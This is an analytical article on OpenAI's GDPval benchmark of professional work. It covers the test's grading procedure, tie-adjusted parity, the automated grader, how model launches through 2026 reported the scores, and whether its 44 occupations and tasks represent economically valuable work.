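# GDPval: the reception and criticism of OpenAI's test of professional work, and its use in model launches

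## How GDPval turns professional work into a score

GDPval tests how well AI models do professional work done at a computer. OpenAI published it on 25 September 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, from lawyers and nurses to film editors, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (the "GDP" in the name). An experienced professional wrote and completed each task. Other professionals then compare that work with a model's, and the headline score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work better or just as good. OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public as a "gold set" and reported its first results on those.

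Most earlier tests of AI models resembled school exams more than paid work. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), describes a progression from MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, to SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs with real payouts. OpenAI wrote that exams and coding contests had helped improve models' reasoning but often fall short of what people handle in everyday work, and SWE-Lancer covers only software. The accompanying paper, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), gives another reason for a new test. Researchers usually gauge AI's economic effect from adoption, usage and growth figures, which lag because a new technology can take years or decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and computers did. Measuring what models can do might give earlier notice of that effect.

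### One task, from prompt to verdict

OpenAI's announcement includes one task, set in a plant that builds cable-spooling trucks for underground mines. In the final test, a truck has to reel a big spool of cable in and out twice. One person positions the spool and keeps it turning while another connects the cable's free end to the test unit and starts the reeling. The manager wants a jig, a fixture that would let one person run the test alone, and the manufacturing engineer's task is to design it.

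An attached PDF gives the size of the cable drum, design information and the structure that the answer should follow. The engineer must model the jig in 3D software and make a PowerPoint presentation, but hand in only a PDF that summarizes the design with snapshots of the model. Stress calculations and cost-benefit analysis belong to separate tasks. The engineer cannot ask the manager questions or submit a second draft. The professional who wrote the task also produced the reference answer, which OpenAI illustrates with an exploded view of the design. OpenAI calls such a finished piece of work the deliverable.

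Every task went through automated screening and at least three human reviews, with an average of five. One reviewer came from the same occupation and checked that a colleague could do the task with the material provided.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't include any model's deliverable for the jig or a verdict on one, so the remaining steps here come from the general procedure. Each model attempted each prompt three times. OpenAI's own models had web search and a code interpreter, and Patwardhan and colleagues had installed a long list of software for them, including CadQuery, a Python library for building 3D parts. With these, a model could in principle write the jig as code, render it and put the pictures into a PDF. The team ran Claude, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, through Claude's web interface to use its new file-creation feature.

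Three graders from the task's occupation then judged each attempt. Each grader saw the prompt, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, ranked the deliverables, and wrote down the reasons. The ranking showed whether the model's deliverable was better than, as good as, or worse than the professional's. With three attempts at each of 220 tasks and three graders per attempt, each model required 1,980 comparisons, which took over an hour each on average.

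Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference poster for *GDPval* shows a professional's deliverable and GPT-5's together for a second public task, again without a verdict. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a standard operating procedure for reservations, as a branded PDF. One attached Word file lists the steps and another supplies the screenshots. Much of the job is arranging this material well, so graders have a lot of layout to judge.

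The blinding was imperfect because the team removed model names from the file names but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognized these habits could guess which deliverable came from a model.

It is also hard to tell what standard the graders applied. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that little is known about how the comparisons work in practice, and they do not know what OpenAI did to make graders think like a paying customer and look past superficial qualities. OpenAI said in its announcement that detailed scoring rubrics add consistency to the grading. In a revised version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues list a rubric among the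 inputs to their automated grader, but not among the materials they showed the human graders.

A three-way verdict also doesn't show how badly a deliverable lost. The team gave GPT-5's losing deliverables to another group of experts, who most often called them acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were either "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert preferred the model's work.

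### The automated grader

Expert grading takes close to 2,000 hours per model, which is expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5. It receives the prompt, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better deliverable. An expert trained in rubric writing drafts each rubric, and a second expert from the task's occupation reviews it. A model then suggests refinements, which an expert checks.

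To test how well the automated grader could stand in for people, Patwardhan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human graders. Each verdict favored the model, favored the professional or called a tie. Identical verdicts counted as full agreement, opposite verdicts as none, and a tie paired with a verdict for either side as half. By this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and human graders, and 70.8% among human graders.

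Five points sounds like a near miss, but the scale does not really start at zero. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% without opening a file. Counted from there, the humans are about 21 points up and the automated grader about 16. Lopsided contests inflate the figures too. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, lost nearly 88% of its comparisons, so a grader that always picked the professional would agree with human graders at least that often on GPT-4o. This is probably part of why both agreement figures were highest for the weaker models. (The paper's own explanation is that weak deliverables are easier to tell from a professional's.)

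The automated grader agreed less with human graders about OpenAI's own capable models, which the team connects to earlier evidence that models often favor their own output. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, such as those that require internet access or programming languages other than Python. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental service and kept human graders for its official results.

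Two professionals from the same occupation often disagree about which of two deliverables is better. Averaging over 1,980 comparisons should remove much of the random disagreement, but it would not remove any bias that most graders might share, such as a preference for better-looking documents.

### The win-or-tie rate

GDPval's main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the model's deliverable to be as good as or better than the professional's. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, won 50% of its comparisons at its highest reasoning setting and tied 21%, for a win-or-tie rate of 71%.

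Brand and Burnham consider wins plus ties the most informative figure because some professional deliverables leave little room for improvement, which makes the highest possible win rate unclear. Counting ties also makes sense for clients who only need work of professional standard, since a tie meets that need as well as a win does.

The trouble starts when readers take 50% as the point where model and professional are equal. The team's poster does this when it places several newer models above a "50% parity line". The following calculation is neither OpenAI's nor Epoch AI's, but it needs nothing beyond the definition. Suppose model and professional are equally good, and graders call a tie in a share *t* of the comparisons. The rest, 1 − *t*, splits evenly into wins and losses. The win-or-tie rate is then

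(1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = (1 + *t*)/2.

When a score counts both wins and ties, parity with professionals is 50% only if graders never call a tie. With 21% ties, parity is 60.5%. GPT-5.2 is still clearly ahead of the professionals, but by 10.5 points rather than the 21 points measured from 50%.

The share of ties also distorts comparisons between models. Brand and Burnham report 60% wins and 14% ties for GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger version of the same model.

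| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win-or-tie rate | Parity at that tie share | Lead over parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (highest reasoning setting) | 50% | 21% | 29% | 71% | 60.5% | 10.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 26% | 74% | 57% | 17 points |

The headline rates differ by three points, while the leads over parity differ by more than six. The lead is half the difference between wins and losses. A reader needs the wins and losses separately to tell which side does better work.

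OpenAI itself uses "win rate" inconsistently. In their cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues define it as how often graders rate the model's deliverable better, and list 39.0% for GPT-5. But in *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, OpenAI gives 38.8% for GPT-5 under the label "wins or ties". Because the two numbers are so close, the cost analysis very likely counts ties as well, despite its definition.

### The first results

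OpenAI tested seven models in September 2025, and a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came first with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. According to the chart figures in TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, GPT-5 followed with 38.8%, OpenAI's older o3 had 34.1%, and GPT-4o was last with 12.4%. Claude led in eight of the nine sectors. All of these scores are below parity whatever the tie share *t*, because a model at parity would score (1 + *t*)/2, which is never less than 50%.

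The rate roughly tripled from GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to GPT-5, released in summer 2025. OpenAI wrote that it "more than doubled" in one part of its announcement and "more than tripled in a year" in another. The chart figures support the tripling, though the interval was somewhat longer than a year. Across models, win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

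OpenAI said that, of the two leading models, Claude excelled at aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at accuracy. The graders' written reasons support the formatting claim well, but the evidence for the accuracy claim is weaker. In the revised paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted these reasons by type of error and found broken formatting in 5.05% of GPT-5's samples and 2.58% of Claude's, and factual errors in 2.22% of GPT-5's and 2.68% of Claude's. They instead credit GPT-5 with following instructions, although it left out required content more often than Claude did (5.40% against 3.79%).

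In *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), The Decoder suspected that neat formatting and strong visuals win points even when the content is no better. It pointed to a chart of results by file format, in which Claude's win rate was 48% on PowerPoint files and 46% on PDFs, but 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 had 22%. The suspicion may well be right, but the chart cannot establish it because, as Patwardhan and colleagues caution, the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations.

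OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5's prompt gives more direct evidence. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated had contained stray black squares. OpenAI wrote a general prompt that told the model to turn its files into images, inspect them and fix any problems. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Formatting may not account for the whole gain, because the prompt also asked for checks of correctness. Still, a GDPval score depends on a model's tools and instructions as well as the model itself, and five points is more than half of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude.

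### How the press reported it

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* appeared on the day GDPval was released. The headline overstated the result in the article, in which AI won or tied 47.6% of comparisons and the professionals were still ahead. Axios also reported that progress was accelerating, and quoted OpenAI's report as calling the improvement "super-linear". In the paper OpenAI released that day, Patwardhan and colleagues write that performance improved "roughly linearly". Axios may have worked from an earlier draft. The article did include OpenAI's warning that its figures showing AI to be about a hundred times faster and cheaper than the experts left out human oversight.

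Ties caused confusion from the start. The 47.6% includes both wins and ties, but TechRadar explained it as the share of cases in which the AI did better than an expert. The original paper added to the confusion by saying, right after the 47.6%, that the models were level or ahead in "just over half the tasks". The revised version corrects this to "just under half".

Some coverage was more careful. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, said that GDPval covers only a very limited part of what people do in their jobs. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* praised the method's rigor and called GDPval the first serious attempt to test AI on the work that keeps the economy running. It also raised the problem that one grader may care most about factual accuracy and another about appearance or usability, yet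 the score adds their verdicts together.

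## How model launches have used GDPval

OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, eleven weeks after publishing GDPval, and put the test in the top row of its results table. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 its "first model that performs at or above a human expert level" because the model beat or tied the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. The announcements of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, in March and April 2026, also included GDPval scores near the top.

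| Model | Launch | Win-or-tie rate | Pro version | Other models in the launch table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 70.9% | 74.1% | GPT-5: 38.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | 82.0% | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex: both 70.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 84.9% | 82.3% | GPT-5.4: 83.0%; Claude Opus 4.7: 80.3%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 67.3% |

OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 performs at an expert level is fair as a description of its GDPval results. The model scored above parity with the professionals even after an adjustment for ties, and OpenAI limited the claim to "well-specified" knowledge work.

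OpenAI described its GDPval results more briefly as the scores rose. It wrote that GPT-5.4 was "matching or exceeding industry professionals" in 83.0% of comparisons. The text of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists a score of 84.9% among other benchmark results and doesn't mention the professionals. A reader unfamiliar with GDPval could easily mistake this score for the share of tasks the model got right.

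### The jump from 38.8% to 70.9%

Some of this jump comes from the choice of comparison. The GDPval row of the main GPT-5.2 table compares the new model with GPT-5, while the other rows compare it with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.1.

Ties matter more. In an appendix to the announcement, OpenAI lists "clear wins" separately, and the ties and losses follow by subtraction.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Change |
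|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | +14.3 points |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | +17.8 points |
| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | −32.1 points |
| OpenAI's "no ties" score | 37.1% | 61.0% | +23.9 points |

More than half of the headline gain in the win-or-tie rate comes from ties. That rate counts a tie the same as a win, although turning a loss into a tie is less progress than turning it into a win. The "no ties" score is the better guide here because parity on it is 50%. By that measure, GPT-5.2 gained about 24 points, still a large gain, and went from clearly behind the professionals to clearly ahead.

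Graders called six times as many ties for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-5. This is odd, because the two models were at similar distances from parity with the professionals, GPT-5 about 13 points below and GPT-5.2 about 10 points above. One would expect graders to find it about equally hard to choose in both cases. Perhaps GPT-5's failures, such as the black squares in its PDFs, were conspicuous and left few close calls, or perhaps the graders' instructions on ties changed between the two rounds. OpenAI's announcement doesn't discuss the difference.

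OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 has tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. These could have contributed a good deal to the 24 points, since a better prompt alone had raised GPT-5's win rate by five points. OpenAI also said that it had made GPT-5.2 better at creating spreadsheets and presentations, which are common GDPval deliverables. One grader said that a deliverable looked as if it came from "a professional company with staff" and praised its layout, but noted that it still had minor errors to correct.

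Another possible explanation is training aimed at this kind of work. When OpenAI published GDPval, it reported that further training had raised the score of an experimental version of GPT-5. This shows that a developer can raise the score on purpose, though not that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on GDPval tasks. Improvement gained this way may not carry over to work outside the test.

GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher than GPT-5.2 on GDPval, but its results on other tests of professional work were mixed. On OpenAI's internal test of investment-banking spreadsheets, the score rose from 68.4% to 87.3%. On two tests that OpenAI does not label as internal, the score rose from 63.1% to 68.1% (OfficeQA) and fell from 59.5% to 56.0% (FinanceAgent). GPT-5.4 therefore got better at much of this work, but the GDPval gain is a poor guide to how much it improved at any particular part.

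### Four tasks out of 220

Some of the 12-point gain may come from more reasoning, because OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at "xhigh" reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at "heavy", a slightly lower level. But the gain is too large to be due to chance in which tasks were in the test.

The same can't be said of the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from 83.0% to 84.9%. OpenAI's announcements give these scores without a margin of error, but a rough one is easy to work out. Take the simplest case, with one comparison on each of the 220 public tasks. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is

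√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which is about 2.4 percentage points when *p* is near 85%. If the two models had done separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 3.5 points, nearly twice the difference itself.

The true error is smaller because both models did the same tasks. A task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so only the tasks with different verdicts matter. A gap of 1.9 points is about four tasks out of 220. If the verdicts differed on 22 tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 might have done better on 13 and GPT-5.4 on nine. Tossing a coin 22 times would give a split at least that uneven about half the time.

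OpenAI may well have collected more than one comparison per task, as it did in September 2025, when it used nine. The standard error of a single score would fall to 0.8 points if all 1,980 verdicts were independent, but verdicts on the same task are far from independent, so the real figure is somewhere between 0.8 and 2.4. GPT-5.5 may be slightly better than GPT-5.4 at these tasks, but a difference of 1.9 points is not enough to tell.

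This calculation also doesn't account for any drift in the grading. GPT-5.2 has a score of 70.9% in both its own announcement and GPT-5.4's, and GPT-5.4 has 83.0% in both its own and GPT-5.5's. OpenAI evidently reused the old scores instead of grading the older models again, so score differences between launches may be partly due to different groups of graders.

The GPT-5.5 table was the first of the three to include competitors' models. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 17.6 points, far more than sampling error could plausibly explain. It leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 4.6 points, or about ten tasks. Whether that lead is reliable depends on how many comparisons OpenAI collected and how it ran Claude. The note on test settings in OpenAI's announcement covers only the GPT models, and GDPval scores are sensitive to tools and prompts. On FinanceAgent, in the same set of tables, Claude Opus 4.7 leads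 GPT-5.5 by 64.4% to 60.0%.

OpenAI sells the Pro versions of its models as its strongest option for difficult work, but they don't always score higher on GDPval. GPT-5.2 Pro beat GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored a point below GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.6 points below GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Pro is well ahead of GPT-5.5 on other tests, with 90.1% against 84.4% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and 39.6% against 35.4% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test.

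Both deficits are small enough to be due to chance. They could also be an early sign of saturation, which happens when top scores are so close to a test's ceiling that the test no longer separates strong models. GDPval's practical ceiling is probably below 100%, since some graders will prefer the professional's work on almost any task.

Ties may also explain why GPT-5.5 Pro scored lower than GPT-5.5. Counting ties with wins hid most of GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, and OpenAI gave only the combined figure for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Pro may still have beaten the professionals outright more often than GPT-5.5 did.

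### GDPval-AA: models against models

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 with results for coding, biology and cybersecurity, and promised a wider set later. That set, published on 9 July in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), had no expert-graded GDPval score. It instead included "GDPval-AA v2", on which the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 1,747.8.

GDPval-AA comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models. It gives each model OpenAI's public tasks in one common setup. An AI judge then compares two models' deliverables for the same task and picks the better one. From many such results the firm computes an Elo score, a type of rating best known from chess. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win a share of

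1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their comparisons. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,759.6 in OpenAI's table, 11.8 points more than Sol. By the formula, Fable 5 should win 51.7% of their contests, so Artificial Analysis (2026) reasonably described the two as similar. Sol has a much larger lead over GPT-5.5, which scored 1,493.7, and should win about 81% of their contests. OpenAI left GDPval-AA out of the text of the announcement and emphasized Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields, on which it put Sol 13.1 points ahead of Fable 5. In OpenAI's September tables, Fable 5 scores 48.7% on that test instead of 40.5%, which reduces Sol's lead to 4.9 points.

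Testing every model in the same setup is an advantage over OpenAI's original procedure, in which Claude ran through its own web interface and OpenAI's models had a different set of tools. An AI judge is also cheap enough to rate every new model soon after its release. But the Elo scores can't show whether a model's work is better or worse than a professional's. They only predict how models compare with each other, and adding 500 points to every rating would leave those predictions unchanged. The gap between two models could be the same size whether both always lose to the professional or both always win.

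Experts preferred GPT-5.5's work to that of professionals or called a tie 84.9% of the time, and Sol scores 254 Elo points higher than GPT-5.5 in GDPval-AA v2. Sol is therefore probably further ahead of the professionals, but the two scales don't match well enough to say by how much. Gemini 3.1 Pro also has both kinds of score, which allows a rough check. Converted with the Elo formula, its 67.3% and GPT-5.5's 84.9% are about 175 points apart if each tie counts as a win, and at most about 420 points apart if ties count as half a win. In GDPval-AA v2, the gap between the two models is 531 points.

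The common setup may have suited Gemini badly. The judge may also be more consistent than people. Human graders often disagree, which pulls every win rate toward the middle, while a judge that always applies the same preferences will turn a modest difference in quality into a lopsided result. That consistency separates the models more clearly but doesn't make the ranking more correct, since the judge could consistently favor the wrong things.

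Artificial Analysis has since moved the test out of its main ranking. In April 2026, GDPval-AA was one of the ten tests in the firm's Intelligence Index, as OpenAI noted when it launched GPT-5.5. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of the index has nine tests, and GDPval-AA, now at version 2.1, is among the additional evaluations that don't count toward it. AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks that the firm keeps private, makes up the largest share of the index's knowledge-work category. Developers can't train on these tasks as they can on GDPval's public ones.

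### The "AGI era" launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman presented his remark as a personal view and, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

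The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include neither GDPval nor GDPval-AA, though GDPval would seem the obvious test to cite with a definition like that. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* page for business customers, published a week later, has no GDPval figure either. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called this "an odd omission" and said that the case for AGI rested on a mix of specialized tests.

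OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* named three benchmarks for professional work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, where the best rival in the table, Claude Opus 5, scored 55.5%. On AutomationBench, which tests the automation of office workflows, Astra scored 41.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right element on a screenshot of professional software. OpenAI also listed the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Astra scored 61.2, below three Claude models.

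These results are good evidence that Astra was the best model yet at several kinds of computer work, but weak evidence that it outperforms humans at such work, because OpenAI's tables compare it only with other AI models. The launch did feature a human comparison for ARC-AGI-3, but that test measures how well a model finds its way in unfamiliar puzzle environments, which is not something people are paid to do. TechRepublic gives scores of 99.9% for Astra and 48% for the average human tester. Astra's score depended heavily on the setup. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the foundation behind the test measured 62.7% with its standard software.

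OpenAI may have left GDPval out because expert grading is slow and expensive, and because GPT-5.5 had already scored 84.9%, which left little room to show progress. Newer tests leave more room, such as AutomationBench or *GDPx* by Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), on which the best model scores 12%. OpenAI may also have left out a disappointing result, but there is no evidence of one. Either way, it made its boldest claim about economically valuable work without reporting a score from its own test that compares models with the people who do such work.

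OpenAI again made professional work the theme when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, using the heading "A new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Agents' Last Exam was again among the main evidence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, whose result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model. In the Intelligence Index, however, Fable 5.2 ranks first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

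## Whether the tasks represent economically valuable work

OpenAI describes GDPval's 1,320 tasks as "real-world economically valuable tasks" in the title of its paper. Whether they represent economically valuable work depends on how OpenAI chose the occupations and what it asked the professionals to write.

### From nine sectors to 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues selected the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Together these make up about three quarters of GDP. The excluded sectors include construction, transportation, and hotels and restaurants. The team assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, then took the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. Retail trade supplied only four, so there are 44 occupations rather than 45. Retail had probably run out of digital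 occupations, since one of its four is private detectives, who earn only $2.39 billion a year in total.

To decide which occupations were digital, the team used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4o labeled each task as primarily manual or primarily "digital/knowledge work". The team weighted the tasks by O*NET's ratings of their relevance, frequency and importance, and kept an occupation if at least 60% of the weighted total was digital.

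The paper shows the whole calculation for counter and rental clerks, who rent out equipment and take in items for repair or cleaning. GPT-4o labeled ten of their 16 tasks digital, which gives a digital share of 63.9%. Some of the labels are hard to defend. GPT-4o labeled advising customers on the care of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as physical. If it had labeled both tasks physical, the share would have been 57.3% and the clerks would have been excluded. About half of their digital share comes from five tasks that consist of talking to customers, such as explaining rental fees. "Digital" here means little more than "not manual", which helps explain why registered nurses have a digital share of 81%.

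The team checked the measure against an established labor economics framework by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work, which is good evidence that the measure separates mental from manual work. But the framework's cognitive scores include dealing with people, and GDPval leaves out tasks that involve communication between people. Rental clerks, and probably nurses, therefore qualified partly because of work that the test doesn't contain.

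GDPval also leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data or proprietary software. The tasks that remain for nurses mostly involve documents, such as care plans. The public tasks cover 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities, such as analyzing data, but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 specific tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count. The 14% figure is less bad than it sounds, because the public set has only 220 prompts, which can't cover many more than 208 tasks unless each covers several. The full set may cover more.

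### Equal numbers of tasks, unequal value

Each occupation has 30 tasks in the full set and five in the public set, and every task has equal weight. General and operations managers therefore count as much toward the score as concierges, although the managers earn $477.16 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.80 billion. The wage shares below are calculated from the totals that Patwardhan and colleagues list.

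| Sector | Share of US GDP | Total wages of the chosen occupations | Share of all 44 occupations' wages | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | $62 billion | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | $741 billion | 24.8% | 11.4% |
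| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | $586 billion | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | $407 billion | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | $583 billion | 19.5% | 9.1% |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | $259 billion | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| Information | 5.4% | $36 billion | 1.2% | 11.4% |

The sectors' shares of GDPval's tasks match neither their shares of GDP nor their shares of wages. Real estate has the largest share of GDP and almost the smallest share of wages, because much of its contribution to GDP is rent rather than pay for office work. Most of retail's wage total is the pay of general and operations managers, who work in every sector.

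The choice of weights can greatly change how much an improvement raises the score. Suppose a model's win-or-tie rate rises from 50% to 100% in the ten real estate and information occupations and stays the same elsewhere. Its GDPval score would rise by 11.4 points, but a wage-weighted score would rise by only 1.6. If the same improvement occurred only for general and operations managers, the GDPval score would rise by 1.1 points and the wage-weighted score by 8.

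Equal weights do have one practical advantage. If *w* is each occupation's share of the wages, a wage-weighted score is about as precise as an unweighted one on

1/Σ*w*²

occupations, which comes to roughly 16. With five public tasks per occupation, the result would be as noisy as a score on 80 tasks instead of 220. A sixth of it would depend on five tasks for managers. OpenAI could publish both versions, but it would need many more tasks in the largest occupations to make the weighted one reliable.

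Tasks within an occupation also differ in value. The team estimated each task's dollar value by multiplying the task writer's reported completion time by the occupation's median hourly wage. In the public set, the values run from $12.59 to $4,114.20, with a median of $174.81 and a mean of $398.46, so a minority of long tasks makes up most of the total. In the first results, from September 2025, models did worst on long tasks, so weighting by dollar value would probably have lowered their scores.

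Even these dollar values measure what the labor costs, which can differ greatly from what the work is worth to a client. For example, two hours spent on a contract clause may protect a sale worth millions.

OpenAI has not claimed that GDPval covers the whole economy. Patwardhan and colleagues call the dataset a "limited, initial cut" of knowledge work. In the conference version of the paper, they add that they could not afford to collect tasks for every industry and occupation, and that they plan to include more industries. A larger dataset would still not be weighted by value if it had the same number of tasks for each occupation.

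### How close the tasks are to real work

Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, called GDPval an "ecologically valid" test, a term from psychology for a test whose conditions resemble real life. Brand and Burnham were more reserved in their February 2026 review, which compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, two other tests of paid digital work. The Remote Labor Index is built from freelance projects, and APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

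Brand and Burnham describe GDPval's tasks as devised by experts, unlike the Remote Labor Index projects, which freelancers had already completed for clients. OpenAI wrote that every task is based on real work products, although it also allowed work "similarly constructed" to an existing piece. The two descriptions are compatible, because a professional can take a job done years ago, write a new prompt for it and replace confidential details with invented ones. Brand and Burnham suspect that cleaning data this way tends to simplify it.

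They also did not know how OpenAI had paid the task writers, and worried that the writers might lack the incentive to make tasks realistic. The conference version lists minimum pay of $40 an hour and occasional bonuses for higher output, subject to quality checks. The pay seems adequate, but a bonus for output gives writers some reason to prefer tasks that are quick to write.

Professionals who reviewed the public tasks gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness. This is some evidence that the tasks are typical of real work, although most of the reviewers came from the pool of task writers. The ratings also apply to each task separately, so an occupation's thirty tasks could all score well and still leave out half of what people in it do.

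A more serious problem is that GDPval gives the model only the files it needs, while an office worker has to find the right ones among many others and keep the company's policies and strategy in mind. The APEX-Agents benchmark imitates these conditions by including duplicate files and unrelated, half-finished projects. When Brand and Burnham wrote, the best score was 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval, even though APEX-Agents tasks take people about two hours on average and GDPval tasks take about seven.

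The tests differ in too many other ways to attribute this gap to the mess. Mercor used AI models to make its tasks harder, gives the tested models no web access, and has an AI judge check each answer against a rubric instead of comparing it with a professional's.

In a more informative OpenAI experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The test used an earlier version of the public set, so its win rates aren't comparable with the main results. The experiment also had no human comparison. The professionals who wrote the tasks knew what they wanted, but another professional who saw only the short prompt might have done worse too.

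The experiment still shows that GPT-5's score depended on someone else specifying the work, which is a large part of what professionals in many jobs are paid to do.

GDPval's tasks are also one-shot, so the model can't ask a question, show a draft or respond to criticism. Brand and Burnham say this makes all three tests less realistic. It doesn't necessarily raise the models' scores, however. A client who received a PDF full of black squares could send it back and would often get a usable one a few minutes later, while the GDPval grader has to judge the first attempt. The format leaves out both the difficulty of working with a client and the help a client can give, and it isn't clear which matters more.

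OpenAI conceded most of this from the start. In its announcement, it explained that a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach, and may then have to revise the brief after feedback. It promised future versions with more interaction and ambiguity. The paper also lists as a limitation that the prompt supplies the full context. This was a fair disclosure, and Brand and Burnham's main objection largely repeats it. The problem is that launch tables rarely include these limits with the score.

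### Web research and hindsight

By Brand and Burnham's count, over half of GDPval's tasks depend on web research. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to find World Health Organization standards online and prepare a quote that meets them. Such research is realistic, but it means the test changes as the web does. Brand and Burnham extracted the links from the public tasks and found problems in two of them. They expect more problems as pages move or disappear.

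About 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period still lay ahead. A newer model can look up what the professional had to forecast.

In the public set, 5% is about 11 tasks. If hindsight turned all of them from losses into wins, the score would rise by five points, which is far too little to explain the improvement since GPT-5 but more than the gap between some models released months apart. OpenAI could fix the problem by blocking pages published after a task's date, though a model may also have learned about later events in training.

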